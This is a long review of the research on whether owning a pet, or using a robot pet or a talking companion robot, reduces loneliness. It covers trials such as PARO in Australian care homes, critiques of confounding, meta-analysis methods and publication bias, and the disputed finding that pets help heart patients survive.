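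Respondents reported whether there was a pet in the household, but not who looked after it. Only eight of the 65 respondents lived alone and so were almost certainly the main carer. Some of the others may have had a dog that someone else wanted. When asked how important the new dog was among their close relationships, 16 of 20 respondents chose "somewhat important" and none chose "most important". The first two survey waves also took place during a strict lockdown, when a new puppy may have been harder work than usual, or more welcome.

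Vet Candy's *New study finds no lasting impact of pandemic pet ownership* quotes Mokos as saying that a new pet "had no effect on the respondents' loneliness" and that dogs make new owners more anxious. The paper itself gives no result for loneliness, though the survey may have included a question about it. Its nine measures of wellbeing are sadness, anxiety, cheerfulness, calmness, activity, waking up rested, having interesting days, a total of the last five, and physical health. For households that gained a dog, the paper reports lower calmness but no rise in anxiety, which was a separate question. The paper is therefore evidence about mood, and people who cite it on loneliness are relying on a quotation.

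### Why owners and non-owners are hard to compare

Most of the other studies compare people who have pets with people who don't, and these groups differ in ways that affect loneliness. *Associations Between Pet Type (Co-Walkable, Indoor-Only, and Ornamental Pets) and Well-Being* (Endo, Mutoh and colleagues, 2025) analysed a Japanese survey of 10,293 people. Of those with a dog or another pet that goes for walks, 7% lived alone, compared with 17% of everyone else. These owners were also more likely to own their home (84% against 65%) and to have a high household income. They were more satisfied with their community, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for these other differences.

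In a made-up example where dogs have no effect on loneliness, people who live alone average 48 points on the UCLA scale and people who live with others average 40. With the Japanese proportions of people living alone, dog owners would average 40.6 and everyone else 41.4. This 0.8-point gap would come entirely from living arrangements, but it would still be statistically significant in a large enough survey.

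Other differences between owners and non-owners can also make pet ownership look worse for people than it is. *Association between Pet Ownership and Mental Health and Well-Being of Canadians*, a survey of 1,500 Canadians in spring 2021, found that owners were lonelier, more stressed and more anxious than non-owners, but these differences disappeared after adjustment for income, health and other factors. *Pet ownership and psychological well-being during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Amiot, Gagné and Bastian, 2022) found a small gap in loneliness among 2,424 Canadians even after weighting owners and non-owners to match the population. Owners scored 2.29 and non-owners 2.23, a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation, and nearly all of it came from women.

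Adjustment can correct only for what a survey measures, and it can't show whether the pet or the loneliness came first. People may get a pet because they are lonely, which is how Kretzler and colleagues explain the higher loneliness of owners in the English study. Adjustment can also hide a real benefit. If dogs reduce loneliness by helping their owners make friends, adjusting for the number of friends will remove that benefit from the results.

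Random assignment would avoid these problems, and researchers have tried it with pets at least once. Amiot and colleagues describe an experiment that randomly assigned some stockbrokers with high blood pressure to get a pet. Six months later, their blood pressure rose less during a stressful task than that of the others. According to Friedmann and colleagues, everyone in the experiment wanted a pet, so the groups did not differ in that respect. But the experiment measured blood pressure rather than loneliness. A similar trial of loneliness could recruit lonely people who want a dog and randomly choose who gets one now and who waits a year. None of the studies of ownership and loneliness discussed here did this.

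### Why owners report benefits that the comparisons don't show

Even within a single study, what owners say about their pets can differ from what comparisons with non-owners show. Vet Times' *Study explores impact of pets on pandemic loneliness* reports on a survey of 1,199 people, supported by the Waltham Petcare Science Institute. In the survey, 85% of dog owners and 75% of cat owners believed that their pets had an extremely or moderately positive effect, but the researchers found no link between having a pet and either loneliness or wellbeing. *The influence of animal ownership on mental health* (Shoesmith et al., 2023) found a similar mismatch among people with severe mental illness. Owners scored their bond with their animal at an average of 39.8 out of 44, but they were no less lonely than people without animals. *The perks of pet ownership* (2023) describes this pattern as common,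 with owners naming benefits in response to open questions while quantitative results show no reliable difference.

Many owners who say their pets make them less lonely are probably reporting momentary comfort, which is real. *The effects of pets and human-pet interactions* describes an experiment in which 164 people spent time with a friend or romantic partner, with either a pet or a stuffed toy dog in the room. They showed more positive facial expressions with the pet than with the toy. The effect seemed short-lived among friends but lingered among couples. Friedmann and colleagues cite a study that asked 68 older Australians about their mood six times a day for a week. Owners were no happier or less anxious overall than non-owners, but they were happier and less anxious when their pet was with them more often. Part of that link may come from where the owners were, since a pet is usually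 present when its owner is relaxing at home and absent when its owner is somewhere stressful, such as the dentist.

An owner who feels better whenever her dog climbs onto her lap has good reason to say that it helps. But she can't observe how her life would have gone without the dog, when she might have joined a choir or phoned her sister more. She may also credit the dog for good evenings at home without counting the evenings out she missed because of it. Owners in *The perks of pet ownership* listed drawbacks as well as benefits. Friedmann and colleagues cite a finding that almost a quarter of older pet owners, and 30% of dog owners, had declined to visit family or friends out of concern for their animal. Drawbacks like these could cancel out a real benefit in average loneliness scores.

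In reply to Gilbey and Tani, the sociologist Adrian Franklin argues in *Miffy and me* (2015) that quantitative studies have not captured how complex loneliness is or how animals fit into it. He proposes close qualitative study and offers a case study of his own life with an animal. He has a point about the questionnaires. The UCLA statement "There is no one I can turn to" leaves respondents to decide whether a dog counts as someone, and the Swiss question excludes dogs altogether. But a case study can't show that a person is less lonely than he would otherwise have been. A questionnaire that asked separately about missing human company and about feeling alone at home would test Franklin's objection better.

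### People who live alone, and strangers in the street

The most promising evidence comes from people who live alone. The RAMP study found a benefit only in this group. Kretzler and colleagues include a study of 830 older American primary care patients in which owning a pet had no clear link to loneliness overall, but was linked to much lower odds of loneliness among those who lived alone. The Australian survey that found less loneliness among dog owners also covered only people living alone.

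Most of the surveys that found no effect would have missed a benefit confined to people who live alone. In the Swiss survey, only about 15% of respondents with a pet or regular animal contact lived alone. If pets lowered loneliness by 0.2 standard deviations only in those people, average loneliness among owners would fall by 0.03 standard deviations, far too little for the survey to detect.

However, *Pet ownership and mental health in United States adults during COVID-19* (Marcial-Modesto, Chin and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 2,906 Americans and found no overall link between pets and mental health. According to Trinity College's *Three is Company*, only people with a partner seemed to benefit. Chin suggested that the extra work of finding pet food and veterinary care in a pandemic may have offset the benefit for everyone else. This result and the earlier finding could both be right, because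 the study measured mental health rather than loneliness, and some people without a partner live with family or friends. But when researchers examine many subgroups, some will show a benefit by chance. Selection is also a particular concern among people who live alone, because someone who is frail or short of money can hardly manage a dog without help, and frailty and poverty may also make people lonely. Pet owners who live alone may therefore be less lonely partly because they are healthier and better off.

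Dogs can also reduce loneliness by bringing their owners into contact with other people. In an experiment in Northern Ireland that Friedmann and colleagues describe, a young woman walked past strangers 1,147 times, sometimes with a dog and sometimes alone. Strangers started an interaction more often when she had the dog. Because the same woman made every walk, differences between dog owners and other people can't explain the result. Endo and colleagues also cite Australian research in which pet owners were more likely to get to know their neighbours, and dog owners received more support from friends they had met through their pets.

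It is less clear that these meetings make people less lonely. A Canadian study followed 139 townspeople without dogs for eight months, during which some got one. The new owners reported less loneliness over the past week when asked a single question, but scored no better than the others on the 20-item UCLA Loneliness Scale. More than a fifth of the participants dropped out, and the researchers didn't adjust for other differences between the groups. Amiot and colleagues cite a six-month study in which new owners were no less lonely than people without pets. Chats about a dog are pleasant, but an owner may need many with the same neighbour before she has someone to call when she is ill.

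Whether owners walk their dogs may matter too. In the Baltimore study, anxiety and depression rose among dog owners who did not walk their dogs and stayed steady among those who did. But only about 16 of the 78 dog owners did not walk their dogs, and some of them may have stopped because their health was failing.

### What a new owner can expect

People who live alone and get a dog can expect to feel better while it is in the room, and strangers will probably talk to them more. They may also be slightly less lonely a year later, but the evidence for that comes from comparing people who had already chosen to get a dog with people who had not, so the dog may not be the cause. For people who live with a partner or family, the surveys give little reason to expect any lasting change in loneliness. How attached owners become to a pet and how much they grieve when it dies are separate questions.

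Researchers have not established that pets relieve loneliness, though some shelters promote dogs as a remedy for it. The same studies don't prove that pets make people lonelier, either. Owners were lonelier in the English study and in one of the Canadian surveys, but the gaps were modest, and lonely people may be more likely to get a pet.

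## What robot pets did in controlled trials

Researchers have rarely assigned people dogs at random, but robots are easy to assign because staff can lend one to a resident for fifteen minutes and give it to someone else the same afternoon. Trials of robot pets can therefore provide the randomised evidence that studies of pet ownership mostly lack. But most of these trials took place in care homes, and many measured agitation or mood rather than loneliness.

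### A robot seal against the same seal switched off

In *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool*, Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017) reported what was then the largest trial of PARO, a robotic seal. PARO weighs about as much as a newborn baby. Software processes signals from its five sensors, and the seal can squeal, move its flippers and tail, and open and close its eyes.

The trial included 415 people with dementia in 28 care homes in South-East Queensland, Australia. Nine homes got the robotic seal PARO, ten got the same seal with its robotics switched off, and nine continued with usual care. The researchers randomised whole homes because residents of a single home might have come across a seal meant for another group. Residents were about 85 years old on average and scored very low on a short cognitive test.

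Residents in the two seal groups had a 15-minute session three afternoons a week for ten weeks. A research assistant handed over the seal with a scripted introduction, left, and returned later to collect it. In earlier PARO studies, someone stayed to encourage the resident, so nobody could tell whether the seal or the person had helped.

Assistants filmed each resident for 30 minutes at the start of the trial and in weeks 1, 5, 10 and 15. In the seal groups, they filmed the 15 minutes before a session and the 15 minutes during it. Trained coders timed how long residents looked at the seal, talked, showed pleasure or seemed agitated. The videos measured momentary comfort. Care staff also rated how often each resident had been agitated over the previous two weeks, which comes closer to measuring a lasting effect.

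The table gives the results for the ten-week period, with effect sizes where a difference was statistically significant.

| Outcome | PARO against usual care | Switched-off seal against usual care | PARO against switched-off seal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at the seal | Not applicable | Not applicable | More with PARO (0.61) |
| Talking | Not applicable | Not applicable | More with PARO (0.29) |
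| Pleasure | More with PARO (0.20) | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Blank or neutral expression | Less with PARO (0.18) | Less with the switched-off seal (0.20) | No clear difference |
| Agitation on video | Less with PARO (0.12) | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Agitation rated by staff | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |

PARO held residents' attention much better than the switched-off seal did, but it wasn't clearly better for mood or agitation. In the raw averages, the switched-off seal produced about 30% of PARO's gain in pleasure and about 60% of its reduction in filmed agitation, and it reduced neutral expressions slightly more than PARO did. These averages are uncertain, so the trial doesn't rule out a real advantage for PARO on pleasure.

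PARO's effect on pleasure was strongest in the first week, with an effect size of 0.78 against usual care and 0.59 against the switched-off seal. By week 10, the advantage over usual care had shrunk to 0.35, and the advantage over the switched-off seal was no longer significant. At week 15, five weeks after the sessions ended, almost no benefit remained. The researchers attribute the early peak to a novelty effect, but suggest that longer or more frequent sessions might have worked better.

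The trial also found a possible harm. Residents with PARO showed more anger in weeks 1 and 5 than residents receiving usual care. In the videos, the anger came from a small group and was not aimed at the seal. Some were angry that PARO had interrupted them, that other residents kept handling it, or that the assistant had taken it away.

The staff ratings are the weakest part of the trial. Many staff left the form incomplete or blank, and the published average changes cover only 209 of the 415 residents. The researchers filled gaps with each resident's last available score, which may have hidden a difference between the groups.

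*The Cost-Effectiveness of Using PARO, a Therapeutic Robotic Seal, to Reduce Agitation* (2018) uses those ratings to compare costs. Over the trial, PARO cost $50.47 more per resident than usual care, and the switched-off seal cost $37.26 more. Each point of reduced agitation, on a scale from 14 to 70, cost $13.01 with PARO and $12.85 with the switched-off seal. These figures imply reductions of about 3.9 and 2.9 points. The trial could not distinguish either reduction from zero, so the 16-cent difference is almost no evidence that either seal is better value. Both cost much less per point than estimates for group activities or sensory programmes. Moyle and colleagues conclude that a soft toy may be good enough where money is short, and that PARO should not replace time with staff.

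### Trials that measured loneliness

The Australian trial did not measure loneliness, which would have been hard to measure in people with such advanced dementia. Two much smaller trials in care homes measured it.

In *Animal-assisted therapy and loneliness in nursing homes* (2008), Banks, Willoughby and Banks compared a living dog with Sony's robot dog AIBO. According to Medical Xpress' *Faux Fido eases loneliness in nursing home residents* (2008), the researchers divided 38 residents of three nursing homes into three groups. One group had a 30-minute visit each week from Sparky, a gentle medium-sized mongrel, another had the same visits from AIBO, and a control group had no visits. After seven weeks, both visited groups were less lonely than the control group, and loneliness did not differ significantly between the dog and robot groups.

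This trial had only about 13 people per group, too few to show that a robot dog works as well as a real one, although people often cite it as evidence of that. A trial of that size has a good chance of detecting a difference between groups only if the difference is larger than about one standard deviation. Sparky, the real dog, could have been much better or much worse than AIBO without the trial detecting it.

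A bigger problem is that the control group received no visits, while one of the researchers, Marian Banks, brought the robot AIBO or the dog Sparky to the other residents' rooms. Those residents may have become less lonely because she came to see them every week. That would also explain why the dog and the robot had similar effects. Residents became attached to both, but stronger attachment did not predict a larger drop in loneliness.

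In an earlier experiment with dogs, Banks and Banks (2005) found that visits to one resident at a time reduced loneliness more than visits to groups. They concluded that socialising was not the main reason dog visits help. The result does count against the idea that dogs help by getting residents to talk to each other. But residents visited alone also had the visitor's undivided attention, so the visitor's company could still explain the benefit. Lonelier residents also improved more, but some of that would happen even if the visits did nothing, because people with extreme scores tend to score closer to the average the next time.

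Robinson and colleagues randomised 40 residents of a care facility in Auckland, New Zealand, either to hour-long PARO sessions twice a week for 12 weeks or to the facility's normal activities (*The psychosocial effects of a companion robot*, 2013). Loneliness fell more in the PARO group. Murayama and Takase, whose trial appears below, put the difference at 7 points on the 20-item UCLA Loneliness Scale, with a standard deviation of about 10. The effect size is therefore about 0.7, which is large for a loneliness intervention.

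Robinson and colleagues used a better control condition than Banks and colleagues did, because residents without PARO had outings, quizzes and discussions to attend. But the registry entry, ANZCTR's *Can the companion robot Paro improve quality of life*, gives several reasons for caution. Quality of life was the main outcome, and loneliness and depression were secondary. The published abstract reports a significant benefit only for loneliness. If PARO did nothing and the three outcomes were independent, there would still be about a 14% chance of at least one significant result. The researchers registered the trial retrospectively, and everyone involved knew who was in which group. A caregiver ran each session, and residents discussed the robot with one another. Caregivers could also bring PARO to residents in its group who became upset at other times, so those residents received more than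 the two scheduled hours a week.

The facility already had a resident dog, but the residents talked to PARO and touched it more than they did the dog, and they talked about it more among themselves. PARO was new, and staff had organised sessions around it, so we can't conclude that residents would prefer a robot seal to a dog in everyday life.

Murayama and Takase cite a third randomised trial that measured loneliness. In it, Papadopoulos and colleagues tested Pepper, a talking humanoid robot, in care homes and found no significant change.

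### Robots in people's own homes

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness* (Murayama and Takase, 2025) studied 73 older people in and around Tokyo who lived alone and felt lonely. Half received a small robot called BOCCO emo for four weeks, and the other half got nothing until the study was over. Among the 68 people who finished, loneliness on the UCLA scale fell by 3.7 points with the robot and 0.6 points without it. The difference of 3.1 points has a confidence interval from 0.4 to 5.9, and the effect size is a little under 0.3.

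BOCCO emo is a talking robot rather than a robot pet, and most of its conversation came from people rather than AI. When a participant told it about her day, her voice message went to a trained operator, who wrote a sympathetic reply for the robot to speak. Operators were available at all hours, and participants exchanged messages 5.5 times a day on average. The robot also delivered automated greetings, quizzes and reminders, and passed on messages from relatives. Murayama and Takase think their findings probably apply to fully automated robots too, because participants described similar experiences. This is weak support, especially since they also report that participants found the conversation authentic because people had written it. The trial is better evidence about regular contact with a kind stranger than about contact with a machine.

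SECOM, one of the companies providing the service, funded the trial and helped to collect the data. Its staff handed out the first questionnaires when they installed the robots and the final ones when they took the robots away. Participants knew which group they were in, and those who had just spent a month with a friendly robot may not have wanted to say they were still lonely. Their contact with friends and relatives stayed at about 37 occasions a month, so the robot neither increased nor replaced it.

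Researchers have also tested simpler robot pets in people's homes. Psychiatric News' *Robot Pets May Improve Positive Affect in Community-Dwelling Older Adults* (2025) reports a trial by Steven Albert and colleagues with 50 older people, 24 of whom had dementia. Half chose a robotic cat, dog, kitten or puppy and kept it for the four-week trial. Their scores for positive emotion rose from 40.7 to 45.9, while scores in the control group fell from 43.7 to 41.6. Negative emotions did not differ between the groups. Family caregivers, who knew which participants had a robot, supplied all the ratings. The robot group also started with lower scores, so some of its rise may have been a drift back towards the average.

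Some participants in that study did not interact much with the robot themselves, but they showed it to visitors, talked about it and asked other people to try it. The researchers suggest seeing the robot as part of the person's surroundings as much as a partner, and recommend that the next trial compare it with a simple stuffed animal.

In the largest home trial, Pollak, Wexler and Drury (2022) gave a robotic pet to 107 older adults leaving hospital and compared them with 113 who received usual care. The two groups did not differ in depression, physical frailty or social frailty (how far someone's social life has weakened). The researchers did not measure loneliness directly, but a robot pet that greatly relieved loneliness would probably have had some effect on depression.

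### An active robot against a quiet one

LOVOT is a Japanese robot on wheels that follows people around, meets their gaze and asks for hugs. According to *Higher oxytocin concentrations occur in subjects who build affiliative relationships*, it weighs 4.2 kg, is as warm as a person, and makes seal-like sounds but doesn't speak. It would be a good way to test whether it matters that a companion seeks people out, or whether a warm object to hug is enough.

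Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University planned a trial of the LOVOT robot. As first registered, *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Robotic Support for Enhanced Later Life (RoSELL)* (2025) would have compared an active LOVOT, a quiet one that sat still and responded only to touch, and no robot. An early listing of the trial on BiotechHunter, titled *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Robotic Support for Enhanced Well-being (RoSEW)*, gives a sample of 60 people.

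RoSELL's design had changed by November 2025. According to the updated entry, the trial compares a LOVOT that participants personalise in a structured ceremony with a standard LOVOT and with usual care plus extra attention. The extra attention addresses the weakness in the trial of Sparky and AIBO. Researchers will also measure loneliness one and three months after the sessions end, which very few robot trials have done. But the trial no longer includes the quiet robot, and the entry contains no results, although the listed completion date was April 2026.

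The other LOVOT studies don't provide the missing comparison. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a pilot in which 15 older people became less lonely over repeated sessions, but there was no control group. *Use of a Social Robot (LOVOT) for Persons With Dementia* reports a trend towards happier ratings on a scale of faces after sessions than before, which shows momentary comfort at best. The closest substitute is still the Australian trial that tested PARO with its robotics on and off.

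### Why the pooled estimates disagree

Several research teams have combined trials like these, and some of their conclusions look contradictory.

*The Effect of Social Robots on Depression and Loneliness for Older Residents* (2024), by Yen and colleagues, pooled randomised trials in care homes and, according to Murayama and Takase, confirmed that robots reduce loneliness. *Wired for companionship*, a meta-analysis listed in January 2026, combined 19 studies with 1,083 older adults and also found a significant reduction, which was larger in institutions than among people living independently. In *The Effectiveness of Social Robots for Older Adults* (2019), Pu and colleagues found that pooled results for agitation, anxiety and quality of life favoured robots but were not significant. The least favourable review, Kim and Jeon's *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies* (2026), covered 34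 randomised studies with 2,476 participants and found a significant benefit for only one of seven outcomes.

| Review | Participants | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yen and colleagues | Care-home residents | Randomised control groups | Less loneliness |
| *Wired for companionship* | Older adults in institutions and at home | Some studies with control groups, some without | Less loneliness, especially in institutions |
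| Pu and colleagues | Older adults | Randomised control groups | No significant pooled benefit; loneliness not pooled |
| Kim and Jeon | Older adults, autistic children, hospital patients and others | Randomised control groups | One of seven outcomes significant; loneliness not pooled |

Much of the apparent disagreement between the reviews comes from measuring different outcomes. Kim and Jeon pooled neuropsychiatric symptoms (such as delusions and apathy in dementia), quality of life, depression, agitation, stress and pain, social skills, and cognitive function. They did not pool loneliness, so their review can't contradict the finding that robots reduce it. Their review does show that the wider evidence for care robots is weak, and they rated none of the 34 studies as having a low risk of bias.

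Kim and Jeon also pooled studies of very different people and machines. Nine of their 34 studies involved autistic children, and 16 used humanoid robots. This hardly matters for their result on agitation, which came from four studies of PARO in people with dementia. The estimated effect was 0.32 in favour of the robot, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.71.

The finding of no significant effect on agitation depended on the statistical method. Reviewers who combine trials have to estimate how much the true effect varies between trials, and four trials are too few to do this precisely. The DerSimonian-Laird method, which Kim and Jeon used in an earlier draft, ignores this uncertainty and tends to produce intervals that are too narrow. They switched to the Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman correction, which widens the intervals when there are few trials. With four trials, it multiplies the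 standard error by 3.18 instead of 1.96. With the same standard error and the smaller multiplier, the interval for agitation would run from about 0.08 to 0.56, and the reduction would count as significant.

Kim and Jeon's only significant result was for neuropsychiatric symptoms, with an effect size of 0.44 and a confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.84. The prediction interval runs from −0.42 to 1.30, so symptoms could get worse in a new care home. When Kim and Jeon left out each of the six trials in turn, the result lost significance five times. In one of the trials, by Petersen and colleagues, a table seems to show symptoms rising in the PARO group, although Petersen and colleagues concluded that stress and anxiety fell. Kim and Jeon assumed that the numbers in the table showed the size of the improvement. Without that trial, the effect size is 0.40 and not significant.

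The results for neuropsychiatric symptoms and agitation are also less independent than they seem, because both calculations include the same three sets of scores. One of these is the Australian staff ratings of agitation, which had many missing forms. The calculations differ mainly because the one for neuropsychiatric symptoms adds a trial of Joy for All robot pets in care homes, which had a very large effect of 1.05.

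The number of reports overstates how much separate evidence there is. Four of the 34 reports came from the same 415 Australian residents, and three other groups of participants also appear in more than one report. Counting each group once leaves 27 groups. Kim and Jeon used each group only once in any calculation.

The favourable reviews also have weaknesses. Murayama and Takase identify only three randomised trials of loneliness in care facilities, which used AIBO, PARO and Pepper. A pooled estimate that depends on these trials is affected by the missing visits in the AIBO trial and the staff-led groups in the PARO trial. *Wired for companionship* includes more studies, but they average only 57 people each. It reports larger effects in studies with control groups, the opposite of what we would expect if uncontrolled studies exaggerated the benefit. Perhaps the controlled studies were more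 often in care homes, where effects were larger anyway, but the abstract doesn't include this information. The 2026 meta-analysis of technology for loneliness, which included robots, found no clear average benefit.

### Machines that talk to older people

*Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety* (Satake, Costello and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 17 studies of machines that hold conversations with older people who do not have dementia. This is the research closest to AI companions. Nine of the studies used robots, and the other eight used voice assistants such as the Amazon Echo, characters on a screen, or chatbots. The participants were better able to report their own feelings than the residents in the Australian trial, and 10 of the studies were specifically of people living alone at home.

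Across ten studies, loneliness fell by 0.35 standard deviations from start to finish (confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). No study found that participants got lonelier. Satake and colleagues found too few good controlled studies to pool, so the figure only compares participants with themselves at the start and includes any improvement that would have happened anyway.

In the Tokyo trial, applying Satake and colleagues' method to the BOCCO emo group alone gives an improvement of about 0.36. Subtracting the change in the control group lowers this to a little under 0.3. The gap is small because the control group barely improved, and it could be much larger in other studies. Satake and colleagues note that the few controlled trials in their review showed only small differences between groups.

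The four robot studies had a larger average improvement in loneliness (0.48) than the six studies of software and voice assistants (0.27). Satake and colleagues suggest that gaze, movement and gesture might help people feel they have company. But the interval for robots runs from 0.02 to 0.94 and contains the whole interval for the other agents, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The comparison can just as reasonably be read as evidence that loneliness also fell among people who talked to software or voice assistants.

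These findings are hard to apply to today's chatbots because the search for studies ended in November 2024. Only one of the 17 studies used a large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT and current companion apps, and its published figures were too incomplete to include in the calculation. The pooled result therefore comes entirely from older systems. Many of these also offered reminders, games or music, which might cheer someone up even if the system is poor at conversation.

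Newer evidence is limited. The scoping review that describes the LOVOT pilot also reports a two-month study of 60 older people living alone, half of whom had an AI care robot. Loneliness, social isolation and depression improved more among those with the robot. In interviews, participants said the robot gave them companionship and restored their daily routine.

### Touch, attention or something to hold

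The trials tentatively suggest that having something to hold accounts for much of a robot pet's calming effect in people with dementia. The switched-off seal reduced neutral expressions as much as PARO did, and no comparison found PARO clearly better at reducing agitation. It isn't certain that touch is responsible, because the switched-off seal also gave residents something to look at and came with a brief visit from an assistant. To isolate touch, researchers would need to compare a seal in the resident's lap with one on a shelf across the room.

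The robotics made the seal more interesting to residents, who looked at PARO more, talked with it more, and at first enjoyed it more. The extra pleasure shrank within weeks, so responsiveness may mainly attract attention and give momentary comfort, at least when the robot responds by squealing and waving its flippers.

Attention from people is the most likely explanation for much of the fall in loneliness. In all three randomised trials above that found less loneliness, the treatment involved a person as well as a robot. Marian Banks brought AIBO to the resident's room, a caregiver ran the PARO groups in Auckland, and operators in Tokyo wrote BOCCO emo's replies. The Auckland trial is the hardest to explain this way, because the control group also had staff-led activities. But in the largest trial that left people alone with a robot pet at home, neither depression nor social frailty improved.

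A robot can also give people something to talk about, as it did in Auckland and in the home trial of robotic cats and dogs. Strangers stop to talk to someone walking a dog in much the same way. In Tokyo, one 84-year-old woman introduced BOCCO emo to her friends and it became a topic of conversation, but participants overall saw and called people no more often than before.

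## Publication bias and failed replications

Many trials of pets and robot pets have had only a few dozen participants, and journals are more likely to publish trials that find an effect. Small samples and selective publication can make the published record misleading even when every study in it is reported honestly.

Suppose a robot pet reduces loneliness, but only by 0.1 standard deviations. Many teams test it, each comparing 20 people who get the robot with 20 who don't. In groups this small, chance typically shifts the measured difference by about 0.32 standard deviations in either direction. A difference has to be about twice that, or 0.64, to count as statistically significant. Only about 4% of the trials find a benefit that large, and those trials report an average effect of about 0.77, nearly eight times the true one.

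Out of 1,000 such trials, about 44 would find a significant benefit and about 10 a significant harm. If journals published all of these and a tenth of the rest, the average published effect would be about 0.23. Someone who checked every paper would find no mistakes and still believe the robot worked more than twice as well as it does. A trial would need about 1,570 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1.

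In *Variability in Human-Animal Interaction Research* (2021), Rodriguez, Herzog and Gee cite a meta-analysis of animal-assisted therapy for trauma in which seven of the nine trials were too small to detect the effects being tested. Five had fewer than 17 participants. In 2005 John Ioannidis argued that false findings are especially common where samples and effects are small, designs are flexible and a field suddenly becomes fashionable. Rodriguez and colleagues think much of their field fits this description. The number of papers they found on therapy dogs rose from 60 in 2010 to 237 in 2019.

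### Pets and heart attacks

The best-known finding about pets and health came from one item in a long interview. Erika Friedmann, who later led the Baltimore study of older pet owners, wanted to know whether isolated people were more likely to die of heart disease. Friedmann, Katcher and colleagues (1980), in *Animal Companions and One-Year Survival of Patients After Discharge*, interviewed patients admitted to a university hospital with a heart attack or angina and followed 92 of them for a year. Eleven of the 39 patients without pets died (28%), compared with 3 of the 53 pet owners (6%). Dog walking didn't seem to explain the difference, because all ten patients who had pets but no dogs survived.

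The result depends on 14 deaths, and it would not have been statistically significant if two of the eleven deaths among patients without pets had happened among the owners instead. Other findings didn't support the idea behind the study. Married patients were no more likely to survive than unmarried ones, and the apparent benefit of pets wasn't limited to isolated people. Friedmann and colleagues acknowledged that owners might differ from other people in personality or social condition, and wrote that it was too early to conclude that pets benefit heart patients.

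Wright and Moore (1982), in *Comments on "Animal Companions and One-Year Survival of Patients After Discharge"*, noted that pet ownership was the weakest of the eight predictors in the study's fullest analysis. They also found an arithmetic error, but correcting it would have made pets look more important. In a reply printed with the letter, Friedmann and Katcher accepted the correction and agreed that the popular press had exaggerated their findings, but they maintained that the link between pets and survival was real.

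*Pet ownership, social support, and one-year survival after acute myocardial infarction* (Friedmann and Thomas, 1995) retested Friedmann's 1980 finding in a larger group, with survival data on 369 patients. One of the 87 dog owners died, compared with 19 of the 282 people without a dog. But the 1980 finding concerned pets of any kind, and that association fell just short of significance (p = 0.085). Whether the study replicated the 1980 finding therefore depends on whether the claim is about pets or about dogs.

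An independent Australian team found the opposite of the 1980 study. Parker and colleagues (2010), in *Survival following an acute coronary syndrome*, questioned 424 heart patients in hospital and checked on them a year later. Pet owners, and cat owners in particular, were more likely to have died or returned to hospital, even after the team adjusted for medical and psychosocial differences. The 1980 study counted only deaths, so this was not an exact repeat, but the result is hard to reconcile with a strong protective effect of pets in general.

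In 2019 Caroline Kramer and colleagues pooled nine studies of dogs and survival and reported that dog owners had a 24% lower risk of death. CBS News quoted her as saying that having a dog "is actually protective against dying of any cause". The 24% figure was not adjusted for other differences between owners and non-owners. *Does dog ownership really prolong survival?* (Bauman, Owen and colleagues, 2020) used adjusted figures from the same studies where possible and found a 7% lower risk, with a confidence interval from 17% lower to 3% higher. The large benefit for heart patients came from three small studies, all led by Friedmann, for which Bauman's team had no adjusted figures.

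Later evidence is still mixed. *Dog, cat, bird, fish, and other pet ownership and mortality*, an Australian study, found 23% lower odds of death over four years among dog owners, with a confidence interval that only just excluded no effect. *Pet Ownership and the Risk of Arterial Hypertension and Cardiovascular Disease* cites research in which dog owners were 21% less likely to die after a heart attack. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, a very large study of heart attack patients found a 40% lower death rate among owners of retrievers but no difference among owners of toy or mixed breeds, which may reflect the kind of person who keeps a retriever. In *Pet ownership and survival of European older adults*, dog and bird owners at first seemed to die sooner, but the difference was not significant after adjustment. The gap is now small, compared with the fivefold gap of 1980, and its direction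 is uncertain. Ordinary differences in health and wealth could explain it.

### Harold Herzog's critique

Harold Herzog, a psychologist at Western Carolina University, has been the best-known critic of the pet effect. In *The Impact of Pets on Human Health and Psychological Well-Being* (2011), he called it "not a fact but an unsubstantiated hypothesis". According to Pacific Standard's *Are Pets Really Good for Us?*, he started out enthusiastic. He collected hundreds of papers and sorted them by whether they found benefits, no effect, or worse health among owners. Association for Psychological Science's *Are Pet Owners Healthier and Happier?* lists his explanations for the disagreement: small and uniform samples, missing control groups, reliance on owners' self-reports, and very few experiments. He owns pets himself and thinks it entirely plausible that they help people. His *Are pets as good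 for us as we think they are?* (2021) still found that the research didn't match what people believed.

With Rodriguez and Gee, Herzog also counted the studies of loneliness. Of 21 studies that compared owners with non-owners, six found owners less lonely and twelve found no association. This is weaker evidence against a benefit from pets than it looks, because if pets reduced loneliness by 0.5 standard deviations, studies with 20 people in each group would still miss the effect about two times in three. Large surveys, such as the Swiss one that found a difference of 0.01 points, are much better evidence than a count of studies.

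One reply to Herzog is that researchers have used the wrong questionnaire. Rodriguez and colleagues cite an evaluation that concluded only 6 of the 20 items on the UCLA Loneliness Scale were likely to change when someone got a pet. A real benefit might therefore not show up in the total score. This is a fair objection to null results, but if most of the scale measures things a pet can't change, such as having nobody who shares your interests, then a pet won't solve most of a very lonely person's problem.

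Another reply is that some people benefit even when the average shows no effect. Dogs differ in temperament and owners differ in how they attach to them, so we'd expect mixed results. Herzog largely agrees, and co-wrote the paper that makes this argument. But researchers need to say in advance who should benefit, or they can explain away any null result by searching for a subgroup that did better.

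### Looking for missing trials

Reviewers can look for signs that some trials went unpublished. A funnel plot shows each trial as a dot, with its effect on the horizontal axis and its precision on the vertical axis. Precise trials cluster near the true effect at the top, and imprecise ones scatter widely below, so the dots should form an upside-down funnel. If small trials with disappointing results stayed unpublished, one bottom corner will be empty. The Egger test measures this lopsidedness by checking whether less precise trials report larger effects. Trim-and-fill estimates how many trials are missing, adds mirror images of the most extreme published trials, and recalculates the average.

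*Efficacy of Technology-Based Interventions on the Reduction of Loneliness*, the 2026 review from Olomouc, checked for publication bias in its seven trials, whose average effect was −0.21. The Egger test was significant (p = 0.003), which suggests a lopsided funnel plot, but trim-and-fill added no trials.
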